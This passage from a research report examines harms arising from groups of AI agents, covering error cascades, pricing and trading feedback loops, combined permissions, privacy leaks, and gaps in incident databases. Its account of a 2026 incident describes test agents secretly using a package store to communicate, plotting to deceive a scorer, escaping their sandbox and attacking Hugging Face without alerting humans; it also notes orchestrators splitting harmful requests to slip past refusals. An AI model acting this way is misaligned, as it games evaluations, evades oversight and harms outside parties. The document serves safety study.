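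Anthropic has seen a good deal of the second kind of uniformity. When it asked agents in a writers' workshop to write short fiction on any subject, in several runs more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned one another about. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

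Reviewers can also fail together because they all read the same false information. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this with three open models from the Qwen family and six ways of organising a team, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. The teams answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers either put an error in the input that the agents shared or gave it to only one agent. Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points with the shared error, depending on the model, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error.

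The teams therefore coped much better with one agent's mistake than with a mistake in their common source. Part of the difference may reflect how many agents received bad information. Planting a different error in each agent would show how much of the damage came from sharing the same one. A single agent that read the false input would also be misled, so a drop in accuracy is not by itself a multi-agent harm. The danger is that people may trust the answer more because several agents agreed on it.

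Shared information also helps explain why most groups chose the worse option in Anthropic's experiment on group decisions. The facts that all four agents knew probably made them lean the same way before they spoke, and any that still disagreed could then have conformed. A secret vote before the discussion would show how much each cause contributed.

### Feedback loops

Agents in a cascade pass on the same error, while agents in a feedback loop react to what the others have just done. These reactions can grow even if no agent makes a mistake. Two well-known feedback loops involved programs much simpler than today's agents.

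In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. He watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which he described on his blog. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. The second seller's program then set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds. The higher price peaked at about $23.7 million.

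Both rules made some sense. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second did not own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if anyone placed an order, which would explain the 27 per cent markup. If each program had been tested against a person who kept the price at $50, the first would have settled at $49.92 and the second at $63.53. Prices kept rising only when the programs reacted to each other, because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If the second seller had charged 0.1 per cent more than the first instead of 27 per cent, the product would have been just below 1, and prices would have fallen slowly. A price cap in either program would also have stopped the rise.

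The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was far more serious. Exchanges keep detailed trading records, which allowed the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to describe the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Share prices were already falling that afternoon when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

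High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. These trades raised the volume, and the selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If traders passing the same contracts back and forth raised that volume from 100,000 to 200,000, the program's target would rise from 9,000 to 18,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

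As prices dropped, many other automated traders paused or withdrew, which left even fewer buyers. The main share indices fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The fall in the futures market stopped after the exchange automatically suspended trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

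Researchers still disagree about how much each party contributed. Kirilenko and others concluded in a 2017 study, which Hammond and colleagues cite, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. These accounts are compatible with a feedback loop, because a loop needs a trigger and can amplify disturbances from several sources.

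A modern agent might recognise that no textbook is worth a million dollars, which a fixed pricing rule cannot do. But it may still carry on if it would lose out by stopping first, like the agents that flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment. Shapira and colleagues also documented loops of repeated actions and uncontrolled use of resources, although a single agent can get stuck in a loop too.

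### When other agents catch the error

The calculations for chains and networks leave out error correction, which is one of the main reasons for using several agents. If a checker caught half of the new errors at each of the 20 hand-offs, the share of correct claims would rise from 67 to 82 per cent. If it caught nine in ten, the share would be 96 per cent. In the network with an R of 1.25, even imperfect checking could prevent unlimited spread, because blocking slightly more than a fifth of all transmissions would bring R below 1.

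A checker can also introduce errors. Suppose 2 in every 100 claims are wrong, and the checker catches half of the errors at each hand-off but wrongly changes 1 per cent of correct results. It removes one error per 100 claims and adds 0.98, leaving almost as many errors as before. Because correct results outnumber errors by 49 to 1, even a low rate of wrong changes can cancel the benefit of checking.

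*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinating agent reviewed the work. The paper reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for the unchecked teams and 4.4 for the coordinated ones, but these figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The unchecked teams did not vote on their answers, so the comparison doesn't show that a coordinator is better than a majority vote.

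Results also varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time and a coordinated team 63 per cent. The unchecked team reached about 55 per cent, so most of the gain seems to have come from researching several things in parallel. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, a coordinated team 28 per cent and an unchecked team 17 per cent. Coordination reduced the loss from using a team, but a single agent still did best. The models date from 2025 or earlier, although similar kinds of team were preferable when the researchers tried newer ones.

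A checker needs something reliable to compare the agents' claims with. Xie and colleagues added a program that intercepts messages, splits them into separate claims and compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. Depending on its setting, it checks all, some or none of the uncertain claims against outside sources, and it labels those it has not checked as uncertain. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent that wrote them. The program prevented the planted error from reaching the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. In the earlier experiment, assigning reviewer agents to check the work was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

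Checks are also more useful in some places than in others. The program that Xie and colleagues built can save effort by fully checking only the agents whose output reaches many others. Yu and colleagues looked for the best place to intervene by measuring how each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combining these measurements along the team's connections. They used this method to predict how strongly errors would affect different teams, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects (1 would be a perfect ranking). A method that ignored the intermediate steps reached 0.47. The sizes of the effects were harder to predict, and the new method was only slightly better at this than the alternatives.

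When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to the one agent that this method selected, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, with 16 per cent more tokens. For two of the three models, this worked about as well as giving evidence to every agent and used a little over half the tokens. Measurements of individual agents can therefore help predict a cascade, provided the tester also knows how the agents are connected. But the researchers took those measurements while the agents were working in their teams, and testing each agent alone would not have produced the same data. Few safety benchmarks test for cascades.

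## Harm from groups of agents that each appear safe

Some group harms involve no error, unlike a cascade, which starts with an error that somebody could find by checking one agent's work. Suppose a company's filing agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, while its correspondence agent can send email but cannot open the records. Neither agent can leak a record alone, but they can leak one together if they can message each other.

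When administrators set permissions one agent at a time, agents that exchange messages can combine their permissions in ways nobody approved. A company can check ten agents in ten tests, but those agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. An attacker needs only one group with a dangerous combination of permissions, and can try to reach it through whichever member is easiest to fool. Multi-agent security therefore has to cover the connections between agents as well as each individual agent.

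### Facts that no single agent gives away

Suppose a hospital refers to its patients by number when dealing with other organisations. Its transport agent tells a taxi firm the postcode district of patient 417. Its pharmacy agent gives a supplier the patient's date of birth, and its appointments agent confirms to an insurer that patient 417 visited the HIV clinic on Tuesday. The hospital's rules permit each release because each could describe many people. In a city of a million, the postcode district might have 5,000 residents, and the clinic might have seen 60 patients that day. If birth dates fall evenly over 80 years, about 34 people in the city share each date.

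Anyone who obtains all three releases can match them by patient number. In a district of 5,000, about 84 per cent of residents share their date of birth with no one else there. A leaked customer list with addresses and birth dates could then reveal a patient's name and expose their clinic visit.

A single agent doing all three jobs could disclose the same facts, but its log would contain every release, and a simple rule could block the last one. With three agents, the hospital needs a joint record of what it has released about each patient, and that record is also sensitive. Giving each outside firm a different number for the same patient may be safer, because it makes the releases harder to match.

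Private data can also spread inside an organisation without appearing in the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, in which a coordinating agent directs others. Each scenario includes sensitive fields and specifies which ones the task requires. The researchers ran five models and checked final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory for unnecessary disclosures.

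Final outputs leaked in 27.2 per cent of the groups' runs, and at least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that auditing only final outputs misses 41.7 per cent of violations. That figure is the difference between the other two, so it seems to be a share of all runs. As a share of the runs that leaked, it would be about 60 per cent.

Single agents leaked more through their final outputs, in 43.2 per cent of runs, so the groups leaked more overall only if their internal messages count. One reason to count them is that an intruder or an infrastructure provider might be able to read stored messages. But El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing among an organisation's own agents as a leak, and they treat leaks as a proxy for harm. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024.

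AgentLeak would probably miss the hospital example. It checks each sensitive field against a list of permitted ones, and the postcode, birth date and clinic visit would all be on the list. Its definition of a leak doesn't cover what permitted fields reveal together.

Agents can also disclose private information because reaching a deal requires it. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests this, without an attacker, in 200 negotiation tasks on subjects such as resource allocation and academic admissions. For example, an agent might have to book a shared microscope for Tuesday because its principal starts chemotherapy on Wednesday. The other agents may refuse if it gives no reason, but the true reason would reveal the principal's diagnosis. Every task is solvable if the agents know one another's private information. Leaks come from an agent's own carelessness, or from other agents that exploit what they learn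 without being malicious.

In an earlier version of the benchmark with 158 tasks, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), all the agents agreed on a solution 51 per cent of the time overall, but only 10.8 per cent of the time in tasks with leakage of 10 per cent or less. This does not prove that discretion caused the failures, since agents also have less time to leak anything when a negotiation collapses early.

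### Whether a group is easier to misuse

A group of agents might carry out a harmful request that a single agent would refuse. A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, could divide the request into parts that each look innocent, so that no other agent sees enough to object. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) compared single agents with groups using a framework called SafeAgents. On *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark of risky programming tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent built with the ReAct method and 83.7 per cent of the time against Magentic, a group with a central orchestrator. The researchers suggest that an orchestrator may pass on harmful intent without detecting it.

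This group was easier to misuse than this single agent, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more agents, because ReAct and Magentic also organise an agent's work differently. *RedCode* found that the same model refused different shares of risky tasks in three frameworks, so some of the 21-point gap might exist without a second agent. Results also varied among centrally directed groups, and a decentralised group called Swarm reached 73 per cent on *RedCode*. On SafeArena, a benchmark for web agents, one decentralised group was safer than the single agent.

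Greater competence could also explain part of the gap. An attack in *RedCode* succeeds only if the agents complete the harmful task, and a team that programs better will complete more tasks of any kind. *ORBIT* (2026) provides a way to check this because it gives the same arrangements of agents both harmful programming tasks and about 1,000 legitimate ones. If a group gained 20 points on both sets, competence could explain the whole increase. If it gained only on the harmful set, a weaker tendency to refuse would be the more likely cause.

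### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an agent collective attacking without authorisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. It had intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

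About 1,200 of the agents instead found a way to use a shared store of software packages as a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

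Most of the discussion on the board concerned tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. More agents found the board as OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July.

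Agents posted questions, results and programs that others could run, and they set up personal mailboxes. They also developed rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan, although some agents ignored these rules. The agent that had started the board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and, by METR's estimate, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

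The agents mainly wanted a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, and agents on the board passed this belief on to newcomers. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

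One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another reproduced the result and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose on 11 July from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Many each specialised in one part of it, and several coordinators assigned the work.

Few agents objected in a way that changed what they did. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

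Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

An important weakness of METR's account is that its investigators delegated much of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to get through. They warn that Sol may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

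### What needed a group

One capable agent could probably have done some of this alone. In May, before the message board existed, an agent that could not reach a file tried to get around its network restrictions. Individual agents also made several of July's breakthroughs. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to one instance of the research model, whereas METR reports that one agent was the first to extract data and another was the first to control a server. The intrusion was not a purely individual effort in either account, because agents used credentials and results that others had posted.

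Some experiments required a group. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe what the scorer does next. On the board, an agent could arrange for a message to reach the others after it had stopped, and at least one such message revealed something about how the scorer ran. Agents also volunteered for tests that were likely to ruin their own attempts. A lone agent that ruins its attempt may be unable to use what it learned, but in a group the other agents can still use the result.

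METR believes the group reached other milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It acknowledges that this is hard to know without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. Giving one agent the group's entire computing budget would be a useful comparison, much like the single-agent condition in CooperBench. The group was also faster because hundreds of agents can try different approaches at once, while a lone agent would have to try them in turn, giving defenders more time.

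The agents were not individually safe, so this is an imperfect example of safe agents forming a dangerous group. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards and had trained the research model to persist and collaborate. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task. A single-agent test could have revealed a willingness to cheat or break out of the test environment, but not agents recruiting one another, dividing up the work or persuading a reluctant member to give up its own attempt.

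OpenAI had seen signs of the group's behaviour before the attack. In late June, its responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the communication at the time.

### A group goal or many similar agents

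Hammond and colleagues call one of their risk factors "emergent agency", a term that covers both new abilities and new goals. The incident is good evidence of a new ability, since the group could learn things about the scorer that no agent could learn alone. It is harder to show that the group had a goal of its own. The agents often called themselves a "collective", but a thousand copies of a model could use that word without sharing anything more than a similar problem.

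The agents' individual incentives explain a lot. Nearly all ran the same model, and many had tasks they could not solve, which gave each of those agents its own reason to look for a way around the scorer. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives each. They judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. METR did not check these classifications in detail. Similar agents also had similar ideas independently. For example, two set up mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes the second did not know about the first.

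But an agent later inspected another's mailbox and deliberately copied the idea. The attack probably also spread through both independent choices and imitation. News of a successful break-in could have persuaded each agent separately, but some joined because others had assigned them work or were already taking part.

A shared incentive does not easily explain why agents gave up their own attempts for the group. One volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath", meaning it would almost certainly fail its task if the experiment did not work. Another agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then agreed after others urged it. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. But agents also arranged to send reports that could help only others, since they themselves would no longer be running.

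OpenAI's account of the training suggests why agents might make these sacrifices without a group goal. OpenAI had trained models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised this habit to improvised channels. It reviewed one training run and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. If each agent had learned to help other agents, that disposition would be enough to produce the sacrifices once the agents found one another.

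The evidence therefore supports emergent agency in the sense of new abilities, but it does not establish that the group had a goal of its own. Testers could look for such a goal by telling some agents that their scores were already final. If those agents stopped contributing, the incentive to score well would explain most of the cooperation. If they continued, testers could repeat the experiment with models that had not been trained to collaborate. Cooperation that persisted through both changes, and as new agents replaced the old ones, would be much stronger evidence of a group goal.

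## Why incident records leave these harms out

A test writer who starts from past incidents can use only those that somebody recorded. Two of the main public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. AIID's editors summarise harms that others have reported, while the OECD monitor compiles its entries automatically from the news. Such collections can miss a harm that needs several agents, or record the victim but omit the other agents involved.

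Suppose a clinic has 400 free appointments next week, and 300 patients each ask an AI assistant to book one. The assistants come from three companies. Each assistant holds two appointments so that its patient can choose, then cancels one the evening before it is due, which the clinic allows. The first 200 assistants take all 400 appointments. The other 100 patients wait another week, while the 200 cancelled appointments go unused. If only one assistant held two appointments, every patient would be seen that week.

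### From the clinic to the news

A harm can be recorded only after somebody notices it. Each of the 100 patients sees a full calendar, which is not unusual, and the clinic sees a bad week for cancellations. Similarly, in the German petrol study described earlier, a driver could not have told that pricing software had raised the margin on a litre of fuel. Economists found the increase only by comparing many local markets.

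If a patient does complain, several parties hold the evidence. The logs of the 200 successful assistants each show two bookings and a cancellation, all within the rules, while the other 100 logs show only a full calendar. The clinic's log shows patients' names, but perhaps not that software made the bookings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing incident reports contain too little information to explain what an agent did. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request. In the clinic's case, all three companies would have to do this, although none of their assistants broke a rule.

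A news report narrows the story further. If one patient's infection got worse during the extra week, a reporter would probably name that patient's assistant or the clinic's booking software, because those are the products the patient used. The AI Incident Database's website is similarly brief when it lists "a trading algorithm" that causes a flash crash as an example of an incident. In the 2010 crash, many programs reacted to one another. The example doesn't refer to a particular crash, so it isn't a misclassified record, but it shows how easily a summary reduces a group to one member.

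The OECD's monitor depends even more on early news coverage. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify whether the event is an incident. A model then writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The monitor adds new articles for only four days, and the OECD warns that the monitor will probably treat later ones as a separate event. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI to find out how agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face. The monitor could record an explanation that takes that long separately from the harm it explains.

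### What the forms allow

Both organisations' forms allow a record to name more than one system and developer. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes four main fields: who developed the AI, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. An editor can enter several names in each, so a record of the clinic's bad week could list all three assistants, the booking software and the companies behind them.

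The record would still have no field for how the systems affected one another, so an editor would have to explain that in the description, which should usually be about 500 characters long. The database shows which companies and products appear in the same incidents, but Atherton and McGregor caution that this establishes only a shared context.

Its rule on causation can also be hard to apply to group harms. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Suppose one of the 200 successful assistants had not existed. The next assistant in line would have taken its two appointments, and 99 patients would have waited instead of 100, most likely including the one with the infection. No single assistant counts as a cause under this rule, although the 200 together clearly do. An editor could solve this by treating all the assistants as one system,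 because the guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include workflows and several components. But the editor would first have to know that the other assistants existed.

Other rules exclude whole kinds of evidence. The guide advises against recording ordinary inconvenience, failures that stay inside a test, and aggregate claims that editors cannot trace to identifiable events. It classifies studies that report only a pattern as "issues", not incidents. The petrol study would probably be an issue, since it estimates average margins and does not identify a sale at which a driver overpaid. Anyone who counted only incidents would then miss some of the best evidence that pricing programs can raise prices together. Editors may depart from these default rules.

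The OECD's reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 items. Item 24 is a checkbox for incidents linked to the interaction of multiple AI systems, with space for a short explanation. Only seven items are mandatory, and item 24 is not one of them. An unchecked box could mean that no other system took part, that the person reporting did not know, or that they skipped the question.

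One mandatory question is how the AI system was related to the incident, and it accepts several answers, such as "direct cause" and "contributing factor". All nine examples that Perset and colleagues give to explain the answers involve a single AI system, such as a self-driving car that misreads a road sign. In September 2025, the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit reports in the framework's format, and the monitor's entries came from news articles.

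### One cause per incident

Researchers who analyse incidents often assign each one a main cause, even when the original record allows several. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, did this for 62 failures of AI agents, 35 from the AIID and most of the rest from companies' and researchers' own accounts. They used four categories: a fault in an individual agent, interaction among agents, poor human supervision, and problems in running many agents.

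Their rule assigns an incident to the first category, starting with the individual agent, in which a working safeguard would have stopped it. The clinic incident would therefore count as an individual fault, because a limit of one booking per assistant would have prevented it. Many harms that only a group of agents can cause would also count as individual faults, since some restriction on each agent could often have prevented them.

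Interaction was the main cause of 7 of the 62 incidents, or 11 per cent. Telukunta and colleagues also recorded secondary causes, and interaction was one of these in another 10 incidents whose main cause they had assigned to an individual agent. Interaction therefore played some part in 17 incidents, or 27 per cent, and a reader who saw only the main causes would miss more than half of them.

These percentages are rough. The 62 incidents are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 6 to 22 per cent for main causes and 18 to 40 per cent for any involvement. A language model did the initial coding, and one of the researchers, who was also promoting the four categories, settled the disagreements. When a model from another company repeated the work, its agreement with the first was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Resolving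 the differences added 13 incidents that the first process had excluded. The group category is also looser than the inclusion test of Hammond and colleagues, because a harm can qualify even if one agent could have caused it.

Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the claim that incident records contain no multi-agent harms. The published accounts mentioned interaction often enough that a coder looking for it could find cases, including one in which an injected instruction passed from agent to agent.

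A taxonomy can also omit such cases even when the database includes them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records from the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection, and excluded any failure that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That rule is sensible for a taxonomy of human–agent failures, but a test writer who used the taxonomy as a general list of what agents do wrong would have no category for harms between agents, because the study's scope excludes them.

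### Rare or unrecorded

Multi-agent harms might be scarce in incident records because they rarely happened. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these risks had received little attention partly because multi-agent systems were rare and those that existed were often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. They were explaining a lack of research, but the same reasoning applies to incident records, since agents that never interact cannot cause these harms.

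The AIID's incidents fit this explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 of them and found that typical ones ranged from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. A scammer can use a cloned voice without any AI agent. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted still made little deliberate use of multi-agent systems outside software development.

The dates in the recoding study are weaker support. All seven incidents caused mainly by interaction date from 2024 or later, which Telukunta and colleagues connect to the arrival of multi-agent systems in real use. But their collection has only five incidents from 2023. If each had an 11 per cent chance of being caused mainly by interaction, there would be a 55 per cent chance of finding none among the five.

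Alternatively, the harms may have occurred without anyone recording them as interactions. The petrol market is the clearest example, because drivers couldn't see what the pricing software was doing. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the AIID probably under-represents harms that occur inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration. Many of the harms described in earlier sections would fall into this group, such as when a team of agents exhausts its company's daily allowance or passes a patient's full record around internally.

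Both explanations are probably right, but for different harms. A sudden event with an obvious victim, such as a market crash or a break-in, will reach the news, so a shortage of such reports suggests that these events were rare. A small loss spread over many people may leave no record, however often it happens.

### What a sample of records can decide

If a researcher draws 1,000 incidents at random from a large database and finds no multi-agent case, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.3 per cent of the recorded incidents are multi-agent. If a share *p* of recorded incidents were multi-agent, the probability of drawing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records drawn, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

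The calculation assumes that a reader can recognise every multi-agent case from its record. If interaction is visible in only one case in ten, because the other nine records name a single product, the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it is never visible, the sample sets no limit. Finding no multi-agent cases in 1,000 records therefore can't show whether such incidents are rare or badly described.

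Telukunta and colleagues have this problem when they apply the same rule to companies. They read public descriptions of 35 deployments of AI agents and found no evidence of controls on interaction. They conclude that fewer than 8.6 per cent of such deployments have these controls. But companies may have controls that they don't describe in public, so the true share could be much higher.

A harm that makes up a negligible share of a general AI incident database could still be a substantial share of the incidents relevant to someone testing agents. If only 60 of the 1,000 incidents involved an agent of any kind, the other 940 could not have been multi-agent, and finding no case among the 60 would only show that at most about 5 per cent of agent incidents are multi-agent.

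Past incident records cannot set a limit on future rates of these harms, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 agents can form 4,950. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful interaction in a year, ten agents would produce one about every 220 years and 100 agents one about every two years. Harms that each agent causes alone would become only ten times as common, so multi-agent harms would make up a larger share of the total.

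If every agent dealt with every other, growing from 10 agents to 100 would raise the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. The actual increase will be smaller, because most agents will never deal with most others. If every agent had exactly five partners, the number of pairs would rise only tenfold, from 25 to 250. A forecast therefore needs data on how many others each agent deals with, which incident databases do not collect.

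### How investigators reconstructed the Flash Crash

Investigators can trace a harm through many interacting programs if they have the right records, as they did after the Flash Crash. The two US agencies that reported on the crash had futures exchange data that tied each trade to an account and a time, so they could sort the accounts into groups and add up what each group bought and sold. This let them see that high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts among themselves. A single firm's log would have shown only that the firm was trading quickly, as it did every day.

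The investigators also interviewed large trading firms about why their programs had paused, because they could not tell from the trades alone. Even with this access, they took almost five months to publish their findings, and prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao until almost five years after the crash. Share records were more scattered than futures records, and in 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges to build a combined record of orders and trades across the US share markets.

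The clinic's investigators would not have any of this. No single exchange handles everything agents do, the three companies do not share account numbers, and no regulator routinely collects their logs.

METR could count the messages between agents in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI ran all the agents and held their transcripts. If ten companies had each run a tenth of the agents, an investigator would have needed ten sets of transcripts and a way to match the messages across them. The attack was the best-documented multi-agent incident of 2026, but it had a single principal, and such incidents are the easiest to reconstruct. It is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could document the others.

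### The agent incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack would qualify for the AIID under its current rules, because the agents broke out of their test and entered a real company's systems. An editor could enter OpenAI as developer and deployer, Hugging Face as the victim, and the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol as the systems. Apart from the second model, the same entries would fit a break-in by one agent. The editor could mention only in the description that about 700 agents took part, divided the work and recruited one another. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June, before the attack, would probably not qualify, since it had not yet harmed anyone outside the test.

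The latest version of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, adds "AI agent systems" to the standard terms that editors use, for systems that carry out consequential tasks in several steps. The list has no term for several agents that affect one another, so a search for the new term would return single-agent and multi-agent incidents together.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a specialised collection that comes closer to recording interaction. It contains 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities made public by 5 September 2026. "Multi-agent system" is one of the 12 settings that a record can mention. The registry also uses ten codes from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and a record can have several. One code is for attackers who tamper with messages between agents, and another for cascading failures.

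None of the ten codes is specifically for miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The cascade code covers faults that spread between sessions or workflows as well as between agents, so it could apply to a single agent that carried a mistake from one session into the next. A count of records with that code would therefore overstate the number of multi-agent cascades, and a count of records with either code would miss cases where two agents undo each other's work.

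The registry's sources probably favour some multi-agent harms over others. Of the 487 records, 285 come from security researchers and companies that disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only 5 of those harmed a real party. People searching for weaknesses tend to look for what an attacker could do, so they are more likely to find an instruction that spreads between agents than a queue that honest agents have blocked. The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, and 75 of these come from a single research website. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that their counts cannot show how often agents fail.

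The registry also counts each campaign as one record, however many agents or victims it involves. This prevents heavy news coverage from inflating the count, but it gives an attack by 700 agents the same weight as one agent deleting a file.

A regulator could improve these records without designing a new form. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more of their 29 items mandatory. The checkbox for interaction would be an obvious choice if it also had an "unknown" option, because researchers could then distinguish incidents in which someone looked for other agents and found none from those in which nobody looked.

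## Why expert lists and single-agent tests leave these harms out

Experts can list a harm before anybody has reported it, so their lists could fill the gaps in incident records. Several lists written since 2025 include harms that need more than one agent, but some influential earlier ones do not. A better list would solve only part of the problem, because every agent can get a perfect score when tested alone even if the group is certain to fail.

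### What the lists contain

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures whether AI agents carry out malicious requests. It uses 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. The paper presents these as a broad range of misuse and names no source for the list. The researchers wrote ten basic tasks per category by hand, and a second person reviewed each task.

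In one fraud task, the agent must find a seller of fake passports on the dark web and email an order. Several agents could share this work, but one can do all of it, so it is not a multi-agent risk under Hammond and colleagues' inclusion rule. The same is true of the other ten categories. Andriushchenko and colleagues built their benchmark to cover a different subject, though they knew of research on harm in groups of language models and cite a 2023 study of it by Tian and others.

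The second list, from a group at Tsinghua University, appears in *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). It has eight risks: leaking sensitive data, losing property, spreading misinformation, causing physical harm, breaking laws or ethical standards, compromising availability, contributing to harmful code, and producing unsafe information without using tools. The paper also lists ten failure modes, such as calling a tool with the wrong parameters. Every definition on both lists describes what one "assistant" does.

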